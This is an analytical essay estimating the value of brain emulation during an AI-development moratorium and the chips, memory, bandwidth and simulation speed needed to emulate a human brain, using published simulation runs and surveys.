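With *D* at 0.3 months and *T* at 12, this comes to about 0.9 percent. Binder lowers it to 0.3 percent because the moratorium is unlikely to be exactly as stable as it would need to be for the money to be most useful. He assumes, generously in his view, that having emulations in time would cut the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points. Multiplying 1 percent, 0.3 percent and 10 percentage points gives a reduction in risk of about three in a million for $100 million.

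This calculation is sensible for a grant-maker, but a government during a halt faces a different question. The moratorium already exists, so Binder's second 10 percent no longer applies. On his own numbers, having emulations before the moratorium ends would then reduce risk by 10 percent of 10 percentage points, or one percentage point. The model also measures only the value of having emulations slightly sooner. It therefore gives a very stable moratorium a value near zero, although emulated researchers would have the most time to work in that case.

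The assumption of a 12-month build matters more, because it relies on an AGI to do the science. If the halt comes before AGI, the build would take far longer, but researchers could also save much more than 0.3 months. Suppose the build would take 20 years and a large programme could halve that. Suppose also that the moratorium has a 50 percent chance of lasting ten years and, with a constant monthly risk of ending, a 25 percent chance of lasting twenty. By Binder's arithmetic, the programme would then raise the chance of having emulations in time from 25 to 50 percent.

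Other changes to the model would make the plan look worse. Binder counts the emulations as a success once they arrive, but they would still have to do their research. If the research took four years after a 12-month build, the moratorium would have to last 60 months instead of 12, and the largest gain from his 0.3 months would fall to a fifth, or less than 0.2 percent.

The monthly risk is also unlikely to be constant, since cheaper computing would probably raise it over time. A rising risk makes an early arrival more valuable and a long build more dangerous. The risk might depend on the emulations too. A government close to having them might keep to the treaty longer, while a rival that feared them might break it first.

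MIRI doesn't think a moratorium is likely either. In the same 2024 update, it calls its policy efforts very unlikely to save humanity and says it pursues them because every other plan it knows of looks worse. So Binder's 1 percent is a reason for a donor to spend money elsewhere, but it would not persuade someone who thinks every route to safety begins with a halt.

Binder also estimates how much early funding would speed up AI, the main danger raised in *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*. He multiplies neuroscience's share of AI progress, which he puts at 3 percent, by the $100 million's share of a year's relevant neuroscience spending, about 7 percent, and finds that the money would bring AGI forward by less than a day. This average could miss the danger if one discovery about how brains learn mattered more than all the rest. To allow for such a breakthrough, he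 assumes a 20 percent chance per decade of one that saves five years, which raises the 3 percent to 10 but still brings AGI forward by only a few days. But money aimed at the brain's learning rules might produce a much larger share of the dangerous discoveries than its share of the budget suggests.

### When the halt begins

A cap on AI computing removes some of Binder's objections, and which ones depends on whether it arrives before or after AGI.

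| Objection | Halt before AGI | Halt after AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Emulations come too late | Rival AI stops improving, but the wait may be decades | The wait may be a year or two, if the law lets AI do the science |
| AI does the work better | Much weaker, since only the models of that time compete | Still strong, unless the law also stops people using existing AI |
| Each copy needs tens of thousands of chips | Still holds | Still holds |
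| Copies run at only a few times human speed | Still holds | Still holds |
| Wrong plasticity rules may change the person | Still holds, with less help in finding the right ones | Still holds, but AI could help to find them |

The plan needs fast science without the competition, but an early halt removes both and a late halt keeps both.

One participant in a forum discussion describes a version of the late halt that might work. AI reaches roughly the level of a very clever human, and the limits of existing chips keep it there. Governments then stop the production of better chips and use the existing ones to run emulations, though inefficiently, while people decide what to do next. This would require people to trust the AI with the brain science but not with the alignment research.

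Living researchers are also a cheaper alternative under either kind of halt, because they need no chips, and a halt gives them more time too. To justify the computing, emulations would have to do something the same people could not do by living through the halt and working at normal speed.

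## How much computing one emulation needs at each level of detail

*Brain performance in FLOPS*, a page by the research group AI Impacts, collects published estimates of the arithmetic a human brain does, which range from 10^12 to 10^28 FLOP/s. With an input that uncertain, the formula for emulation-years would be useless to a government. But much of the range arises because some people have estimated how much computing would match what a brain can do, and others how much would copy the way a particular brain does it.

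### Matching a brain and copying one

Carlsmith's figure of 10^15 FLOP/s, which Binder used when he considered distillation, is an estimate of how much computing would be enough to do any task that a human brain can do. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and used several methods. One counts the operations needed to model the brain's mechanisms closely enough to preserve its performance. Another takes a part of the brain whose job machines can already do and scales up the computing they use to the whole brain. He also derived an upper limit from the brain's energy use, since physics sets a minimum energy for each bit that a computer erases, and looked briefly at how much information the brain's parts exchange. He warns that the numbers are rough. They describe hardware that would be enough if the right software already existed.

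*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts his figure as the amount needed for "brain-like competence in a brain-like way", and treats modelling the brain cell by cell as a different approach. The difference matters here because an emulation of a researcher needs her memories and training, which lie largely in the pattern and strength of her synapses. It has to store that information and compute what each synapse does, even if a program that needs less computing could give the same answers.

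Simulating a system can take far more computing than the useful computing the system does. A commenter on AI Impacts' page compares a group of molecules with an old Z80 processor. Simulating a few large molecules and a couple of thousand small ones in real time takes a powerful computer, while a cheap embedded chip can perfectly reproduce the Z80, even though the molecules do no more useful computing than the Z80 does.

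Other estimates of the brain's capacity are fairly close to Carlsmith's. Eric Drexler compared AI systems with the parts of the brain that do similar tasks and concluded that the brain's basic capacity is below 10^15 FLOP/s. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses a central value of 10^16, with a range of 10^15 to 10^17, and warns that a "brain-equivalent" is only a unit of comparison. AI Impacts estimated how many times per second signals cross connections in the brain, then converted this into FLOP/s using the ratio of FLOP/s to communication it had found in a handful of supercomputers.

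Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap, *Whole Brain Emulation*, is about copying a brain in a computer. AI Impacts reports the roadmap's figures for the three levels of detail that participants in Sandberg and Bostrom's workshop found most plausible. The spiking network level includes each neuron's firing and the changing state of its synapses. The electrophysiology level adds the voltages along each neuron's branches and the ion channels, the pores that let charged particles through its membrane. The metabolome level adds the concentrations of the chemicals inside and around the cell.

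The table compares these with the two scenarios in the 2025 survey by Zanichelli and colleagues and with Binder's estimate, all for an emulation running in real time. The last column divides each figure by the 67 trillion FLOP/s that a brain model can use on one H100, assuming the program achieves that full peak rate.

| Estimate | What it covers | FLOP/s | H100s for the arithmetic alone |
|---|---|---|---|
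| Drexler | Matching: AI systems compared with brain regions | under 10^15 | under 15 |
| Carlsmith | Matching: four methods combined | 10^15 | 15 |
| *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* | Matching: synaptic events counted as operations | 10^16 | 150 |
| AI Impacts | Matching: signalling rate converted to arithmetic | 9 × 10^15 to 3.4 × 10^17 | 130 to 5,000 |
| Binder | Copying: detailed scenario, with plasticity and computational shortcuts | 3 × 10^17 to 10^18 | 4,500 to 15,000 |
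| Sandberg and Bostrom | Copying: spiking network | 10^18 | 15,000 |
| Zanichelli and colleagues, simple scenario | Copying: point neurons | at least 1.7 × 10^18 | at least 25,000 |
| Zanichelli and colleagues, detailed scenario | Copying: five compartments per neuron | 1.4 × 10^19 | 209,000 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | Copying: electrophysiology | 10^22 | 150 million |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | Copying: metabolome | 10^25 | 150 billion |

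The levels of detail that the workshop found plausible differ by a factor of ten million in the computing they need. At the electrophysiology level, one emulation would need more than 100 million H100s, which is how many will exist at the end of 2027 according to the forecast Binder uses. In that case, the plan would fail even without a compute cap. Sandberg and Bostrom expected supercomputers to manage the spiking level by 2019 at the earliest, electrophysiology by 2033 and the metabolome by 2044, but those dates assumed that hardware would keep improving.

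The roadmap's full range is wider still, from 10^15 to 10^30 FLOP/s, with storage between 5 × 10^15 and 1.12 × 10^28 bits. The upper storage figure is about 7,000 times all the data in the world in 2024, by the count in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*.

FLOP/s also leave out memory, which matters more than arithmetic for an emulation. One critic of such comparisons points out that a human-sized brain in real time and a hamster's brain at a thousand times real time need similar amounts of arithmetic. But the human brain has roughly a thousand times as much to keep in memory.

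### Rebuilding the survey's two scenarios

In the simple scenario, each neuron is a leaky integrate-and-fire unit. It has a single voltage that rises with incoming current, leaks back toward its resting value and triggers a spike when it crosses a threshold. Each synapse responds to a spike with a current that rises and then fades.

In the detailed scenario, each neuron has five compartments. The Hodgkin-Huxley equations describe how the sodium and potassium channels in its membrane open and close to produce a spike. The synapses follow the Tsodyks-Markram model, in which each spike uses up part of a synapse's resources, which then recover. The model covers changes in synaptic strength that last from milliseconds to seconds.

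Both scenarios leave out long-term plasticity, neuromodulators (chemicals that alter how whole groups of neurons respond), and glia (the brain's non-neuronal cells). Zanichelli and colleagues stress that even the detailed scenario is not an upper bound.

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repository*, published the data behind the survey, and Binder took the cost of one neuron and one synapse from it. Time advances in steps of a tenth of a millisecond, so a program goes through 10,000 steps for each simulated second. At every step, a neuron takes 345 operations and a synapse takes 8. For the whole brain, this gives:

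**neurons: 86 billion × 3.45 × 10^6 FLOP/s = 3.0 × 10^17 FLOP/s**

**synapses: 170 trillion × 8 × 10^4 FLOP/s = 1.36 × 10^19 FLOP/s**

**total: about 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s**

Synapses account for 98 percent of the total computing. One neuron needs over 40 times as much computing as one synapse, but there are about 2,000 synapses per neuron.

The same method gives a lower bound for the simple scenario. Simulating an integrate-and-fire neuron takes 4 to 40 operations per millisecond, so all 86 billion neurons need at most 3.4 × 10^15 FLOP/s. Even if each synapse took only one operation per step, the synapses would need 1.7 × 10^18 FLOP/s, close to the roadmap's figure for a spiking network. So if a program updates every synapse at every step, replacing the detailed neurons and synapses with the simplest ones reduces the computing needed by at most a factor of eight.

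### From 209,000 chips to about 20,000

The number of chips depends on more than arithmetic. The chips must also hold the state memory, which is all the data on neurons and synapses that the program needs while it runs. And they must move that data between their memory and their arithmetic circuits fast enough to keep up, which is the memory traffic. The same chips do all three jobs at once, so the requirements do not add up. Whichever is largest is the binding constraint:

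**chips per emulation = the largest of arithmetic chips, memory chips and traffic chips**

where

**arithmetic chips = FLOP/s needed ÷ (FLOP/s per chip × utilisation)**

**memory chips = state memory ÷ memory per chip**

**traffic chips = bytes moved per second ÷ (bytes per second per chip × share of that peak achieved)**

By this reasoning, Binder estimates that the detailed scenario needs 209,000 H100s for arithmetic alone. Zanichelli and colleagues thought Colossus, a cluster of 100,000 H100s that Elon Musk's company xAI had built, could run the same scenario. But they put its speed at 10^20 FLOP/s, which includes the matrix circuits that Binder thinks a brain model cannot use. Without those circuits, the cluster's peak is about 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP/s in half precision (16-bit numbers instead of 32-bit), slightly less than the scenario requires.

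Storage is a smaller problem at this stage. At 16 bytes per synapse, the emulation's state takes up 2.7 petabytes, which would fit in the memory of 34,000 H100s with 80 gigabytes each.

Memory traffic is a much larger constraint. A clock-driven program, which updates every synapse at every time step, must read all 2.7 petabytes 10,000 times per simulated second, or 27 exabytes (27 billion gigabytes) per second. An H100 can read about 3 terabytes per second, so this would take 9 million chips. An H100 can do about 22 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte, but the synapse model needs only 8 operations for every 16 bytes, so the arithmetic circuits would be idle most of the time. Allowing for a tenfold saving from keeping related data close together, Binder estimates about 900,000 chips.

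Lu and colleagues, who ran the human-scale test described earlier, also report in *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) that memory size, memory access and communication between chips are bigger bottlenecks than arithmetic. Hardware trends are making this worse. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, peak arithmetic speed has grown about threefold every two years, while the rate at which chips can read memory has grown 1.6-fold.

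#### Updating synapses only when a spike arrives

Most of the updates in a clock-driven program are unnecessary. Neurons in the cortex fire between one and five times per second, so well over 99.9 percent of a synapse's 10,000 updates per second occur when no spike has arrived. An event-driven program updates a synapse only when a spike reaches it. Between spikes, the quantities in the Tsodyks-Markram model decay along known exponential curves, so the program can calculate their current values in a single step.

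That jump takes about 100 operations, compared with 8 for one ordinary step, but the program makes it far less often. At one spike per second, a synapse needs 100 FLOP/s instead of 80,000, and all the synapses together need 1.7 × 10^16 FLOP/s. The neurons need as much computing as before, because the voltages along their branches keep changing between spikes, and they now account for about 95 percent of the arithmetic. The total falls from 1.4 × 10^19 to 3.2 × 10^17 FLOP/s, a factor of 44.

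Real programs would save less. When a neuron fires, its 2,000 or so target synapses are scattered across memory, and graphics processors handle scattered data badly. Spikes must also travel between chips, and nobody has published a benchmark of this for tens of thousands of chips. Binder therefore assumes a saving of 10 to 50 times, with a central value of 25. Zanichelli and colleagues expect savings of a few orders of magnitude for synapses, but warn that the benefit shrinks in dense networks with high firing rates.

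#### Precision, learning and pruning

Half precision doubles a chip's arithmetic speed and cuts the basic state of a synapse from 16 bytes to about 10.

Modeling long-term plasticity increases the computing needed, because each synapse must also store a record of recent activity, a calcium level and other variables. Binder estimates that these take another 16 bytes per synapse, which brings the state memory to about 5 petabytes in full precision, or 3.5 in half precision. He also doubles his estimate of the arithmetic.

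Finally, he considers pruning, which means deleting weak synapses from the model. Because many synapses are weak and only a few are strong, Binder suggests that modellers might be able to delete 50 to 90 percent of them. His central case assumes a smaller cut, from 3.5 petabytes to 2.

The table follows the three requirements through these stages. The largest number in each row sets the size of the fleet.

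| Stage | Arithmetic chips | Memory chips | Traffic chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed scenario, clock-driven | 209,000 | 34,000 | 900,000 to 9 million |
| With long-term plasticity | 450,000 | 60,000 | 1.8 to 18 million |
| Event-driven, half precision | 9,000 | 44,000 | 12,000 to 36,000 |
| With moderate pruning | 9,000 or fewer | 25,000 | 7,000 to 21,000 |

In the last two rows, memory determines how many chips are needed. Binder rounds 44,000 chips down to 40,000 for his pessimistic case and 25,000 down to 20,000 for his central one. For his optimistic case, he prunes the state memory to 1 petabyte, which would fill 12,500 chips, and rounds that down to 10,000.

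These figures seem about right when compared with two existing machines. El Capitan, an American supercomputer, has 5.4 petabytes of fast memory, barely enough to hold one of Binder's emulations with plasticity and no pruning. Zanichelli and colleagues put the typical cost of such a machine at $600 million. Lu's test spread 47.8 trillion synapses over 14,012 chips with 16 gigabytes each, or less than 5 bytes per synapse. Even at that rate, Binder's 170 trillion synapses would fill about 10,000 H100s, and the synapses in the test were far simpler than Binder's.

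### Where the reduction is weak

The arithmetic column differs from Binder's, which gives about 5,000 chips after the switch to event-driven updating. He counted the saving from half precision twice, by halving the FLOP/s and then dividing by the H100's half-precision rate, which is double the ordinary one. Correcting this does not change the size of his fleet, because memory still needs more chips than arithmetic does.

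Low utilisation could change this, however. The neuron equations alone need about 2,300 H100s running at their peak half-precision rate. If the program achieved only 10 percent of that rate, the equations would need about 23,000, slightly more than his central fleet.

#### How often neurons fire

Binder's own inputs cast doubt on his claim that memory traffic stops being a problem once the program is event-driven and falls "well below" the limit set by memory capacity. He assumes that each spike reaching a synapse moves 64 bytes and that scattered access achieves 10 to 30 percent of a chip's peak reading rate. At one spike per second, traffic then needs between 12,000 and 36,000 chips, compared with 44,000 for memory capacity before any pruning. The upper end of that range is not far below the memory limit.

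Traffic grows in proportion to the firing rate, while memory stays the same. At three spikes per second, which Binder calls a more conservative average for the whole brain, traffic needs 36,000 to 109,000 chips. Traffic and memory need the same number of chips at a firing rate between 1.2 and 3.6 spikes per second. Pruning does not change this rate, since it shrinks both equally. If half precision also cut traffic by a third, the rate would rise to between 1.8 and 5.4 spikes per second, which still overlaps with Binder's range for the cortex.

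His fleet estimate is therefore right only if a human brain averages about one spike per neuron per second, or if programmers find better ways to arrange synapses in memory. Lu and colleagues ran their model at average rates of 7, 15 and 30 spikes per second. If a working emulation needed 7 spikes per second, traffic would require 85,000 chips even at the favourable end of Binder's range.

#### Learning rules that nobody has written

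Binder's allowance for plasticity covers the mechanisms that scientists have already put into models. In some models of learning, a synapse strengthens or weakens according to the calcium level inside it, which is awkward because that level changes continuously. Binder suggests updating it 100 times per second, or perhaps 1,000 times if the model must capture its fast rise, and argues that the fleet would stay the same size because arithmetic is no longer the constraint.

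That figure again leaves out memory traffic. Reading and rewriting one 4-byte number at every synapse 100 times per second moves 136 petabytes per second, which would take the peak memory bandwidth of 45,000 H100s. At 1,000 updates per second, it would take 450,000. An event-driven program avoids this traffic only if it can also calculate the calcium level in one step when a spike arrives. This may be possible, because calcium also decays between spikes, but it becomes harder if the level depends on the voltage in the surrounding branch.

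The rules scientists have yet to discover are a larger uncertainty. Over hours and days, learning depends on chains of chemical reactions inside the synapse and on which genes the neuron switches on. If an emulation had to track 25 chemical quantities at every synapse, at 4 bytes each, the extra 100 bytes per synapse would require another 210,000 H100s. If modellers could instead summarize the chemistry in one or two numbers, Binder's allowance would cover it. He thinks such a summary is plausible because many biological processes have simple ones, but nobody has found it yet.

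#### Pruning and the number of synapses

Binder's central estimate of 20,000 chips assumes pruning, and without it the estimate is 44,000. He acknowledges that nobody has validated pruning in a biophysical brain simulation. Engineers routinely prune artificial neural networks and can retrain them to make up for the loss, but retraining an emulation would change the person. Pruning might also damage learning in particular, since the brain could later have strengthened a synapse that is weak today.

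The number of synapses is uncertain. Binder uses 170 trillion, but *Digital Twin Brain* puts the human total at 1,000 trillion, and *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* gives between 100 and 1,000 trillion for the cortex alone. Zanichelli and colleagues say scientists understand surprisingly little about how many synapses each neuron has in different parts of the human brain. Memory and traffic scale in proportion to the total number of synapses, so if the true count is 1,000 trillion, Binder's central fleet grows from 20,000 to nearly 120,000. Sampling more human tissue would narrow this range and cost very little compared with an emulation.

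### How much detail is enough

The hardware needed for extra detail depends mostly on where the detail is added. One more byte for every neuron adds 86 gigabytes, about the memory of one H100. One more byte for every synapse adds 170 terabytes, or about 2,100 H100s. Tracking a hundred chemical signals at every neuron would add only about 430 chips, so the missing neuromodulators might need little extra hardware if they act on whole cells. An extra compartment in every neuron adds arithmetic equal to about 460 chips at peak rate. Binder's central fleet could support about 40 compartments per neuron before arithmetic required more chips than memory did, if the program ran at the chips' peak rate.

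The next table applies these computing requirements to some levels of detail that an emulation might need. It uses 170 trillion synapses, one spike per second, full utilisation and no pruning.

| What a working emulation turns out to need | H100s per emulation | Binding constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Point neurons, fixed synapses of 5 bytes | about 10,000 | Memory |
| Five compartments, with learning handled at each spike | about 44,000 | Memory |
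| The same with 500 compartments | about 230,000 | Arithmetic |
| Five compartments and 100 more bytes at every synapse | about 260,000 | Memory |
| The roadmap's electrophysiology level | about 150 million | Arithmetic |

The first row describes an emulation that cannot learn, so it would be no use for research. It does show that simplifying the neurons further would not let emulations run on little hardware, because the synapses would still have to be stored, even though point neurons in an event-driven program need arithmetic equal to only about 300 H100s.

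Modellers disagree about which row is right. Simple models have had some success, such as Shiu's model of the fly, which uses integrate-and-fire neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues cite Carlsmith for the view that two to five compartments are enough in many situations to capture how a neuron's branches interact with its cell body.

*The case for emulating insect brains using anatomical "wiring diagrams"* (2018) estimates that a fly's brain modelled with point neurons needs only 10^9 FLOP/s, but warns that such neurons are almost certainly too simple to be realistic enough. The warning predates Shiu's result, but Shiu tested only some circuits and did not test learning.

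Work on single neurons gives some support to the warning. In *FCI neuron TCNs*, Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues (2026) trained a small artificial network of fixed size to predict the spikes and voltage of each of 24 detailed neuron models from its synaptic input. They treated worse predictions as a sign of a more complex neuron. They concluded that the shape of the branches and the nonlinear response of synapses make human cortical neurons more complex. A point neuron has no branches, so it would lose whatever they contribute. But the experiment only compared models with other models, and it doesn't show whether a person's reasoning depends on that extra complexity.

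Detailed models can also have far more than five compartments. *Analytic Performance Modeling and Analysis of Detailed Neuron Simulations* (2019) puts the upper end at 20,000 differential equations for a single neuron. A Hodgkin-Huxley compartment has at least four, so the survey's five-compartment neuron has about 20. If the computing needed grew in proportion to the number of equations, an emulation with 20,000 per neuron would need about 2.3 million H100s. But modellers often build such neurons to study them, and an emulation might not need every equation.

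Hardly anyone expects emulations to simulate individual atoms. Atom-level simulations usually cover less than a microsecond, while an ion channel can take milliseconds or longer to open. Zanichelli and colleagues think simulating even one whole neuron this way is out of reach, though atom-level simulations could help scientists choose parameters for simpler models.

### What evidence would settle it

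Zanichelli and colleagues propose finding the required level of detail by experiment, starting with small animals. Researchers would record neural activity in a worm, a fish larva or a fly, and then map the wiring and the main molecules in the same animal. They would build models of it at several levels of detail, tune each on part of the recordings, and test its predictions against the rest. They would also use light to switch chosen neurons on or off in the living animal, and check which models predicted the response.

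A level would be sufficient for that animal if adding detail no longer improved the predictions and removing detail made them worse. A brain responds a little differently each time it meets the same situation, so Sandberg and Bostrom suggested ignoring prediction errors smaller than this variation.

The test is difficult, partly because data sets that combine wiring and activity from one animal are extremely rare. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a summary of the survey, names the shortage of good experimental data as the main barrier to better models, ahead of hardware. Recordings alone often fit many different settings of the same model, so a detailed model could lose to a simple one because its settings are wrong, even if the detail matters. This is why the experiments that switch neurons on and off are so valuable.

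Current benchmarks are also too short and too coarse. ZAPBench, one of the most advanced, tests how well a model predicts 30 seconds of activity in more than 70,000 neurons of a zebrafish larva, recorded at one frame per second. A point-neuron model could do well on such a test even if it got every individual spike wrong, and 30 seconds is too short to reveal errors in its learning rules.

To test whether an emulation could do research, scientists would have to compare learning over days or weeks. They could train a living mouse and its emulation on the same new task and see whether both improved at the same rate and remembered it a week later. Anthony Zador and others have proposed an "embodied Turing test", in which a simulated animal must behave like the real one in unfamiliar surroundings. A version that included learning would come closer to what the plan needs. If emulations with a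 few bytes of learning state per synapse passed, that would support Binder's memory figures. If they passed only when the model tracked dozens of molecules at each synapse, an emulation would need several times as many chips as he estimates.

The answer might still not apply to people. Zanichelli and colleagues believe that recording every neuron in a living human brain will never be possible. For human cells, scientists would have to rely on slices of tissue removed during surgery, which they cannot use to study how a person learns. If emulating human neurons requires more detail than emulating mouse neurons, the first sign might be a human emulation that could talk normally but not remember the conversation.

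## How fast an emulation could run

Supporters of the plan often imagine emulations that experience a hundred or a thousand years per calendar year. Binder expects about five at most. Both sides are extrapolating, because nobody has yet shown a simulation of a whole human brain running in real time, even with the simplest neuron models.

### What large simulations have achieved

Modellers usually report a slowdown, which is the number of seconds a machine takes to simulate one second of brain activity. It is the inverse of the speed factor, so a slowdown of 65 means a speed factor of 1/65.

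Two teams have simulated as many neurons as a human brain contains, with synapse counts scaled to their computing budgets. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022) describes the test on 14,012 graphics processors. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a human-scale simulation on LineShine, a new supercomputer in Shenzhen, and a 2025 simulation of a mouse's cortex on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. The figures for the four older runs in the table come from *Digital Twin Brain*.

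| Run | Neurons | Synapses | What it modelled | Time step | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Gene/Q, 2012 | 65 billion | 16 trillion | simple neurons, wiring based on a macaque's | 1 ms | 388 |
| K computer, 2014 | 1.9 billion | 11 trillion | a network of spiking neurons | 0.1 ms | about 2,480 |
| K computer, 2019 | 6 billion | 24.5 trillion | a layered sheet of cortex | 0.1 ms | 322 |
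| K computer, 2020 | 68 billion | not listed | a human-sized cerebellum | 0.1 ms | 416 |
| Lu and colleagues | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | a human-sized brain of point neurons | 1 ms | 65 to 119 |
| Fugaku, 2025 | 9 million | 26 billion | a mouse's cortex, with detailed neurons | not listed | not listed |
| CerebroSim, 2026 | 86 billion | 100 trillion | a human-sized brain of point neurons | not stated | not stated |

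Lu's simulation took 65 seconds to produce one second of brain activity when its neurons fired 7 times per second on average, 78.8 seconds at 15 spikes per second, and 118.8 seconds at 30. People often cite the slowest timing and describe the simulation as 120 times slower than a living brain. Neurons in the cortex fire between one and five times per second, so the 65-second timing is the fairest. At that speed, a day of experience would take about two months to simulate, rather than four.

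Between 7 and 30 spikes per second, each additional spike per second added about 2.3 seconds to the run time. If the same trend held at lower rates, a nearly silent brain would still have taken about 50 seconds. Those 50 seconds were probably spent updating the neurons and waiting for the slowest processor, since every processor must finish a step before any can begin the next.

To reach a speed factor of 5, the same model would have to run about 325 times faster. Binder's central fleet of 20,000 H100s could read memory four or five times faster in total than Lu's cluster, so better software would have to account for the remaining factor of roughly 70. The model was also much simpler than an emulation would be. It had 28 percent of the synapses that Binder assumes, their strengths never changed, and signals travelled between neurons instantly. The number of neurons in each small block of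 tissue and the likelihood of connections between blocks came from an MRI scan of one of the researchers, but the software drew the individual connections at random.

The mouse simulation gives some idea of how much computing detailed neurons need. According to Feng and colleagues, it used 145,728 nodes (the separate computers that make up a supercomputer) and achieved an estimated 7.3 × 10^15 FLOP/s. That is about 62 neurons per node and 800 million FLOP/s per neuron. At the same rate per neuron, a human brain would need 7 × 10^19 FLOP/s, five times the figure in the survey's detailed scenario. This assumes that the simulation ran in real time on Fugaku. If it ran slower, as the other large runs in the table with a known slowdown did, the requirement would be higher.

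CerebroSim has the most synapses of any run in the table. Feng and colleagues also tested smaller pieces of the brain on fewer nodes. As the model and the machine both grew by a factor of 128, the computing time stayed between 2,867 and 2,930 seconds, so size alone did not slow the calculation much. But they do not state how much brain activity was simulated in that time, so the slowdown cannot be calculated from their account. They also do not state the length of the time step, but 0.1 milliseconds seems more likely than 1 millisecond. Spikes took an average of 76 steps to reach their targets, which would be 7.6 milliseconds with the shorter step and an implausibly slow 76 milliseconds with the longer one.

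Some smaller models have run faster than real time. *Digital Twin Brain* lists a simulation of a cat-sized cerebellum, with a billion neurons, that took 0.78 seconds per simulated second on 1,280 processors, a speed factor of about 1.3. The cerebellum is an easy case because its wiring is regular and its neurons average only about 85 synapses each. At that average, the cat-sized model would have had about 85 billion synapses, one two-thousandth as many as a human brain. The simulation also used long time steps of one millisecond.

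### How much of a machine a brain model can use

Estimates of chips per emulation often start from a chip's peak arithmetic rate. Utilisation is the share of that peak that a program achieves, and for CerebroSim it was very low. Each LineShine node has a peak of 120.6 trillion FLOP/s, which gives:

**peak rate: 18,432 nodes × 120.6 trillion FLOP/s = 2.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s**

**utilisation: 2.44 × 10^16 ÷ 2.2 × 10^18 = 1.1 percent**

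The main reason is memory traffic, which is also a problem for Binder's fleet. The processor does so little arithmetic on each piece of data that it spends most of its time waiting for the next piece.

The graphics processors in Lu's run did no better. Each had a peak of about 9 trillion FLOP/s. *Digital Twin Brain* reports that they reached 1.7 percent of that peak when adding up the currents flowing into each neuron, 0.6 percent when updating voltages, and less than 0.1 percent when adding up incoming spikes.

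Wang and Aimone (2024), in *On the path toward brain-scale simulations*, say that Lu's model had roughly a tenth of the brain's synapses and used roughly a tenth of the FLOP/s of an exascale machine, which can do 10^18 operations per second. They infer that today's largest computers are in the right range for modelling every synapse. But the tenth they cite matches the cluster's peak rate, and the program used only about a hundredth of that peak and ran at 1/65 of real time or slower. Their comparison shows that the largest machines could probably hold a whole brain of simple synapses, but not that they could run it at a useful speed.

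A fleet of H100s might run at more than 1.1 percent of its peak. LineShine's peak of nearly 200 billion FLOP/s per core probably includes its circuits for multiplying matrices, while Binder's figure for the H100 leaves such circuits out. The five-compartment neurons in the survey's detailed scenario, which take 345 operations per step, also need much more arithmetic than CerebroSim's point neurons. A program that does more operations on each byte spends less time waiting for data.

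Even so, 345 operations are too few to use an H100 fully. Such a neuron has about 20 changing quantities, which take up 40 bytes in half precision, so a program that reads and rewrites them at every step moves 80 bytes. In the time that takes, the chip could do about 3,600 operations, so its utilisation could reach at most about 10 percent. At 10 percent, the neuron equations alone would need more chips than Binder's central fleet has.

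A program could avoid much of this traffic by loading a neuron once, advancing it ten steps and only then writing it back. In theory, that raises the ceiling to nearly 100 percent. It works only if no signal sent during the ten steps has to arrive before they end, which depends on how long signals take to travel in the brain.

### A memory saving that would erase the person

An emulation could not use CerebroSim's largest memory saving. CerebroSim's synapses never change, and the software draws their targets, strengths and delays at random according to statistical rules. So instead of storing them, it can regenerate them whenever a neuron fires by starting a random-number generator from the same seed. In a test on 144 nodes, this method and a more compact index together reduced memory use to 21.8 percent of the original.

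A particular person's wiring has no such seed. Genes and development may produce some of it by general rules, but the part that stores what a researcher has learned differs in every brain. A brain generated from those rules would have the right wiring statistics but none of her memories. Even if the original wiring could be generated, the emulation would have to store every change that learning makes to a synapse.

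An emulation could use the compact index by itself. The index drops entries for neurons that have no targets on a given part of the machine, and it works whether the wiring is random or real. In the same test, it cut memory use to 65 percent of the original. But CerebroSim's original index was unusually wasteful for a model spread over so many processes, and Binder's estimate of memory per synapse may not include much such waste.

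### The time limit on each step

A chip that is short of time cannot simply skip ahead, because the state of the brain at each moment depends on its state just before. With steps of 0.1 milliseconds, a simulated second takes 10,000 steps, one after another. If the emulation runs at a speed factor of *N*, then

**time available per step = 100 ÷ N microseconds**

Within that time, every chip must update its neurons, process the spikes that have arrived and exchange new ones with the other chips.

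Binder applies this to his central fleet of 20,000 H100s, a number set by the memory needed to hold the synapses. Each chip simulates 4.3 million of the 86 billion neurons. At 345 operations per neuron, each chip must do about 1.5 billion operations per step, which takes about 11 microseconds at the H100's peak half-precision rate.

At five times real time, the chip has 20 microseconds per step, which leaves 9 after the neuron equations. At ten times, it has 10 microseconds, less than the neuron equations alone require. At a hundred times, it would have one microsecond. Feng and colleagues measured 1.07 microseconds for a message to make a single hop across LineShine's network, so the chips would have no time to compute.

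Binder concludes that an emulation could run at up to about five times real time. His calculation helps show why running at a hundred times real time or more is so hard, but five is probably too high, because the 9 microseconds left over are not enough time for the synapses.

After pruning, each chip in the central fleet holds about 5 billion synapses. If neurons fire once per second, spikes reach about 490,000 of them per step. On Binder's assumptions about memory traffic, processing those 490,000 takes between 35 and 104 microseconds. A real-time emulation has 100 microseconds per step, so it would just about keep up, but one running at five times real time has only 20.

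Lu's timings give a rough check on this. His run took longer at higher firing rates, and the extra time implies that each processor handled between 1.3 and 2 billion additional synaptic events per second. An H100 reads memory about three times faster than those processors, so it might handle 4 to 6 billion. The central fleet needs about 5 billion per chip to run in real time at one spike per second. That again suggests a speed factor of about 1, before counting the extra work per event that an emulation's synapses would need in order to learn.

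The table shows the highest speed that each kind of work would allow on 20,000 H100s.

| Work to finish in each step | H100s needed for real time | Highest speed factor on 20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron equations at peak rate | 2,300 | 9 |
| Neuron equations at 10 percent utilisation | 23,000 | 0.9 |
| All arithmetic, with Binder's allowances for learning and overhead | 9,000 | 2 |
| Synapse traffic at 1 spike per second | 7,000 to 21,000 | 1 to 3 |
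| Synapse traffic at 3 spikes per second | 21,000 to 62,000 | 0.3 to 1 |

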